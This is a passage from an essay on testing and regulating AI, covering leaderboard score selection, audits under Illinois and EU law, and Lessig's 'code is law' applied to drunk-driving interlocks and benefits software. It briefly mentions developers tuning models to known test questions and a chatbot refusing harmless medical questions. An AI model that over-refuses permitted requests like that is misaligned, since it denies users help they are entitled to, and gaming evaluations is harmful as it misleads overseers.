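After the criticism, Arena promised to label a provider's score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Singh and colleagues had asked it to go further by publishing every score and capping private variants at perhaps three at a time. Hoffman and Beato could fairly cite this episode, since public scrutiny produced a partial repair without a regulator. But it took months of work by researchers from a competing company, and the providers that had picked their best scores faced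 no penalty beyond some bad publicity.

### What a single score leaves out

Even an honestly obtained score can leave out things a buyer needs to know. Overall accuracy, for example, doesn't show how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer.

A guessing rate means little without the accuracy figure. A model that knows 80 of 100 answers and guesses on 60% of the rest gives 12 false answers. A model that knows only 50 and guesses on 30% of the rest gives 15, although its guessing rate is half as high.

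A test that asks each question once can also make a model look more dependable than it is. If a model has a 97% chance of answering correctly each time, and its errors are independent, it has only about a 74% chance of getting ten in a row right. The second number matters more to a hospital or bank that will ask similar questions thousands of times.

Better tests can measure guessing and consistency, which supports Hoffman and Beato's case. But publishing the results would not oblige a developer to improve them.

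### Who has to act on a bad result

In July 2023, at the White House's request, seven companies promised to test their AI systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Hoffman's company, Inflection.

Independent experts are an improvement on the company's own testers because they have less reason to overlook a bad result. But the commitments were voluntary, so a company that got a bad result could decide for itself whether to delay a release.

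MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that from January 2028 an Illinois law, SB 315, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. These developers will be unable to skip an audit to avoid an embarrassing result. However, they will still choose the auditor, and a compliance audit may find that a company followed its procedures without showing that its model is safe.

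AVERI, an auditing organisation led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, argues that credible audits need deep and secure access to information that companies don't publish. Auditors also need to keep test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train its model to answer them. MINT describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts.

The European Union goes further than Illinois. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and the European Commission can fine developers that don't comply. The same article requires them to report serious incidents without undue delay, although the scope of that duty depends on how regulators read one definition, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains.

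Requiring a test by law doesn't make it a good test. *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, warns that benchmarks feed into decisions under Article 51 of the Act about which models face the stricter duties. It criticises GPQA as 448 multiple-choice questions that don't test reasoning. If a test like that helps decide which companies the law covers, the law may cover the wrong ones.

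Imposing consequences without an agreed test also causes problems. In June 2026, Anthropic had to take its Fable and Mythos models off the market because of American security concerns. Hoffman, who accepts intervention against major threats, objected on Masters of Scale that officials had applied no visible principle and had not explained why they singled out Anthropic. He is an investor in the company, but the objection is sound. Officials could meet it by publishing in advance which test results would lead them to stop a release, and by letting the company contest the finding. They would have to revise those thresholds as models and tests improved, and the rising target of a public benchmark would be most useful to a regulator for that purpose.

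## Software as regulation and the meaning of “Law Is Code”

Fines and blocked releases act on the companies that make software. Software also regulates its users by determining what they can do. The law professor Lawrence Lessig made this idea famous in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. He identified four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning how the physical or digital world is built. A man deciding whether to drive home drunk faces a legal constraint (prison), a social one (his friends' disapproval) and a market one (a higher insurance premium if he is convicted). An architectural constraint would be a car that won't start if he is drunk.

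Online, the architecture consists of software and hardware, which Lessig called code. His claim that "code is law" means that code can control behaviour as effectively as a statute. Regulation by code controls behaviour through what software or hardware makes possible or impossible, rather than through a legal penalty after the act.

Lessig worried about who writes the code and who answers for it. He called the statutes that legislators write East Coast code and the software that companies write West Coast code. *Constructing Reality Bit by Bit*, John Leslie King's 2001 review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, explains Lessig's example of copyright. American law lets a reviewer quote a book without permission, but software that controls every use of the text can take that freedom away without a vote in any legislature. In a preface reprinted in *Code version 2.0* (2006), Lessig expected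 commercial technology, backed by law, to do much of the controlling, and he thought liberty needed government to protect it.

### What Hoffman and Beato mean by the reversal

The title of chapter 8 of *Superagency*, “Law Is Code”, reverses Lessig's phrase “code is law”, which means that software can function as law. The reversed phrase suggests that law can take the form of software and so enforce itself. Arango reports only that Hoffman treats code as a sort of law that builds constraints into a technology, which is closer to Lessig's idea.

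Longer View's *AI Optimism, Agency and the Social Contract* (2026), a blog post about the book, describes two examples that help clarify the book's position. On page 170, Hoffman and Beato imagine a car that detects the driver's blood alcohol and locks. They also discuss Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, which uses facial recognition to find people on a ban list and turns them away even if they have a ticket. On page 174, they write that "almost all laws are largely dependent on your voluntary decision to comply", and that police are only one part of a social order that also depends on cooperation, trust and shared norms.

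In these passages, *Superagency* predicts automatic control without recommending it, and they read most naturally as a warning. If voluntary compliance holds society together, a car that locks to stop a drunk driver also removes a valuable choice to comply. That reading fits the book's concern for agency, but it doesn't help a legislator decide which automatic controls to allow. The two examples also differ in an important way, because Congress voted for the technology that stops drunk drivers, while nobody outside the company voted on the arena's ban list.

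The arena's owner has used facial recognition for purposes that have little to do with safety. NYSBA's *Privacy vs. Security* describes a woman who took her daughter to see the Rockettes at Radio City Music Hall, which has the same owner. Staff turned her away because her law firm was suing the company, although she was not working on the case. By 2026 the arena's system was also flagging activists who oppose facial recognition, according to Schneier on Security's *Facial Recognition at Madison Square Garden* (2026), and the arena switched the system off for Taylor Swift's wedding.

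Other writers had reversed Lessig's phrase before Hoffman and Beato. *Codelaw (an essay for "Rebooting America")* (2008) applied the reversed phrase to welfare software. Primavera De Filippi and Samer Hassan applied it in 2016 to contracts that run on blockchains, according to the P2P Foundation's *Code Is Law and Modes of Coercion*. The phrase can cover at least four ideas, each of which can be illustrated with a car.

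| Idea | Version with a car | Who sets the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software constrains users | The engine will not start when a sensor detects alcohol | Whoever designs or orders the sensor |
| Software enforces a company's own rules | A lender disables the car after a missed payment | The lender |
| Programmers translate a statute into software | The car applies the legal alcohol limit | The legislature, and programmers where the statute is unclear |
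| Officials revise law as often as companies revise software | A regulator updates the sensor's permitted error rate every year | The regulator |

*The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* describes starter interrupters, devices that creditors already install so that they can disable a borrower's car remotely.

### A car that will not start

Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) three years to write a standard requiring new American passenger cars to have technology that prevents impaired driving. Carmakers would then have two to three years to comply, which explains the six-year limit that Newly Possible's *Ideal enforcement* mentions. NHTSA asked for public comment in January 2024 and missed its deadline that November. In July 2026, Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* was still correcting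 social media posts about the law. If NHTSA had issued the standard that month, carmakers would have had until at least mid-2028 to comply.

The requirement is also looser than "kill switch" suggests. Congress asked for systems that "prevent or limit" driving, so a system that only slows the car to a crawl could comply. The law does not give the police a remote switch. The hard case is the strictest version, a system that keeps the engine from starting at all.

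The main advantage of enforcing a law through software rather than penalties is prevention. Many American states already make convicted drunk drivers install an ignition interlock, a breath tester connected to the starter. The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving reports in *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) that these devices have blocked more than 5.7 million attempts to drive since 2006. Walford (2026), in *In-Car Breathalyzers Have Stopped 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts*, gives a figure of 336,000 for 2025, or about 920 a day. These figures don't measure how many people were stopped or crashes prevented, since one driver may try three times in an evening and another may borrow a car. But penalties clearly fail to prevent a lot of drunk driving. Walford reports that drunk-driving deaths have risen by 17% since 2019.

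False positives are the lock's main weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 1,000 starts is by a driver over the limit, and that the sensor catches 95% of these drivers but also blocks one sober driver in 1,000. In a million starts, it would stop 950 drunk drivers and 999 sober ones. If police used the same sensor only on drivers they already suspected, half of whom were drunk, it would flag about one sober driver for every 950 drunk ones.

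The sensor is equally accurate in both cases, but testing everyone means testing a great many sober people. The error rate would have to fall to one in 100,000 for sober drivers to make up only about 1% of those it blocked. The record of interlocks in convicted drivers' cars is therefore weak evidence of how a sensor would perform in every car.

In an emergency, a lock can do harm even when the sensor is right. Mind Matters' *Congress Boosts “Kill Switch” Technology to Control Drivers* (2023) complains that there would be no override, however urgent the journey. Congress did not rule one out, but the worry is reasonable. Someone slightly over the limit may need to escape a wildfire or a violent partner. A court can excuse the driver afterwards, but a lock stops them before they can explain. An emergency mode that capped the car's speed and recorded each use would help. Some drunk drivers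 would misuse it, but the record would let a prosecutor act later.

Police officers can also use discretion. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue for preserving some inefficiency in enforcement because people are better than machines at taking circumstances into account. But discretion also lets officers treat drivers unequally. Stanford CIS (2010) notes that several legal scholars favour more regulation by architecture because it is less discriminatory or more effective. That is an advantage, provided the sensor works equally well on everyone.

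The lock does worse on privacy. Police test a small share of drivers, while a sensor in every car would test every driver on every trip. The sensor would reveal much less if its readings never left the car. If the carmaker could pass them to an insurer or the police, the lock would also become a surveillance system.

A driver charged with an offence can challenge the breath test in court, but when a car will not start, there is no charge for a court to review. Representative Thomas Massie objected that the law makes government "judge, jury, and executioner", according to The Daily Signal. He overstates the punishment, since the driver loses a journey and not their liberty, but he is right that the driver gets no hearing. A later apology from the carmaker would not help a nurse who missed a shift because the car would not start.

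Liability could make false alarms more common. Fortune's *Infrastructure bill mandates new cars include anti drunk driving technology* (2021) points out that a drunk driver's victim might sue the carmaker if the detector had malfunctioned. A sober driver stuck in a car park would rarely sue, so a carmaker that wanted to avoid lawsuits would set the sensor to block too many people.

On balance, the alcohol interlock is much easier to justify for convicted drunk drivers than for everyone, because a court has already heard their cases and they are more likely than other drivers to be drunk. For everyone else, a warning or a speed cap seems a better place to start. Oxford Law Blogs (2023) describes a similar range for speeding, from a dashboard alert to an automatic ticket, and places the interlock at the extreme end because it makes the offence impossible.

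### Rigid rules and repeated mistakes

James Grimmelmann, a legal scholar, accepted that software regulates but thought Lessig was wrong to treat it as a kind of architecture. His *Regulation by Software* (2005) identifies four features of software as a regulator. Software applies fixed rules and cannot weigh a broad standard such as "reasonable care". The people it governs may be unable to see its rules, and they cannot ignore them. The whole system can also fail suddenly. Whether software is a good regulator depends on how much these features matter for the problem being regulated.

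All four matter for the car. The sensor applies a numerical limit, and the driver may not know how the manufacturer set it. A driver can break a speed limit to reach a hospital but cannot drive a car that won't start. A faulty update could also strand a million people on the same morning, which no police force could do.

Software errors in Colorado's benefits system produced hundreds of thousands of incorrect calculations, according to *Codelaw*. The legal scholar Danielle Citron traced the errors to more than 900 rules that programmers had coded incorrectly. On those figures, each bad rule led to more than 200 wrong decisions on average. Software repeats a mistake for everyone it covers, while a caseworker who misreads a rule harms only the people on one caseload.

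Madison Square Garden's software appears to do what the owner wants, and the objection is to the owner's rule. Better testing, which would have helped people in Colorado, would not help the lawyer at Radio City.

One correction to Colorado's software could in principle repair every future case, but a state may not pay for it. *Codelaw* was written by a lawyer who dealt with similar errors in Massachusetts and often heard there that the state had no money to fix its software. In New York, advocates had to sue in federal court to get sweeping changes. The essay's more serious concern is software that isn't clearly wrong. Where a statute is ambiguous, the programmer has to choose a meaning, and programmers often have no legal training and do not answer to the public.

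The car would require such choices too. Most American states set the blood alcohol limit for drivers at 0.08%, but Utah sets it at 0.05%, so the car might have to apply a stricter limit when it crosses the border. States also disagree about whether a drunk person commits an offence by sitting in a parked car with the heating on. Somebody has to settle these questions before the car leaves the factory. *Codelaw* proposes opening such software to inspection and letting outsiders submit difficult cases before its release. Hoffman and Beato should like this proposal, since it applies their idea of public testing to government.

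Some legal theorists have a deeper objection, which would apply even to software without errors. Hildebrandt, in *Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past*, stresses that code-driven law fixes its thresholds in advance, as when an insurance contract raises the premium once a car detects a certain level of fatigue in the driver. Code then takes effect without people first having to interpret and apply it, as they do with a written law, so it skips the stage at which someone could argue about what the rule means. Laurence Diver, in *Digisprudence*, therefore wants designers to build in ways for people to understand and contest what the code does.

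Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law*, agree that law is changing in important ways but warn against exaggerating how conceptually new the change is. They borrow the legal scholar Roger Brownsword's distinction between technology that helps people apply rules, technology that applies the rules itself, and technology that removes the option of breaking them. Colorado's system applied rules itself, while the locked car removes an option, as walls and locked doors have always done. Their warning seems right about the concept, but in practice software can single out one lawyer in a crowd and change its rule overnight, which a wall cannot do.

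Newer AI also weakens the complaint about rigidity. Grimmelmann was writing about ordinary software, but a language model in the car could consider a driver's claim that the house was on fire. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers a future in which AI agents help write, interpret and enforce law. Using AI in these ways would bring back some judgment, but drunk drivers could lie to the model, and two drivers with the same excuse might get different answers. A driver who disagreed with the model would still need a person to appeal to.

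### Private code and public permission

Hoffman and Beato resist making developers get official permission before they release a product. Yet a product's software can require its users to get permission every time they act, and can enforce this more strictly than any licence. A developer who breaks a licensing law may still have a working product and a chance to defend it in court, whereas a drunk driver whose car is locked by its software cannot drive illegally at all. People who oppose prior permission because they value agency should therefore be at least as suspicious of software that imposes it.

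The two positions don't contradict each other outright. A licence can delay a product for everyone, whereas software usually restricts only people who have chosen to use it. The best reply for Hoffman and Beato is that a company can quickly change a restriction that works badly, and that users can leave if it doesn't. This is a good reply for an ordinary chatbot, because if the chatbot refuses harmless medical questions, users will complain or switch to a rival, and the company can loosen the rule within days.

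Hoffman and Beato also want public rules to change faster. According to Shortform, they propose "adaptive regulation", which starts with basic principles and changes in response to results, as software does. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, sensibly suggests that laws should state goals, rights and limits and last a long time, while the detailed regulations under them change constantly. Legislators would still vote on the goals. But people need to know which rules apply to them, and frequent changes make that harder. NHTSA has also worked far more slowly than this, missing the deadline for the first version of its impaired-driving standard.

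Public law can change quickly when enough people are angry. Federal rules led carmakers to build 1974 models that would not start until the people in front had fastened their seatbelts. Congress ended the requirement in October 1974 because millions of drivers hated the device and knew whom to blame. A sensor that wrongly stopped a few people each day would not produce the same pressure.

Speed doesn't help when nobody can change the code. Some blockchain contracts are self-enforcing and hard to alter later. Werbach (2020) writes that such contracts have already failed spectacularly several times, and that making them unchangeable inevitably creates the possibility of catastrophe.

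The other half of the reply, that users can leave, fails more often. Someone who needs food stamps cannot apply to a rival government. A borrower with bad credit may find that every willing lender requires a starter interrupter. If the law required a sensor in every new car, buyers could avoid it only by buying an old one. Leaving would not have helped the lawyer at Radio City, because the software was meant to keep her out. In cases like these, the people the code restricts need much of what they would expect from a public authority: a published rule, a reason for the decision and a person who can overturn it.
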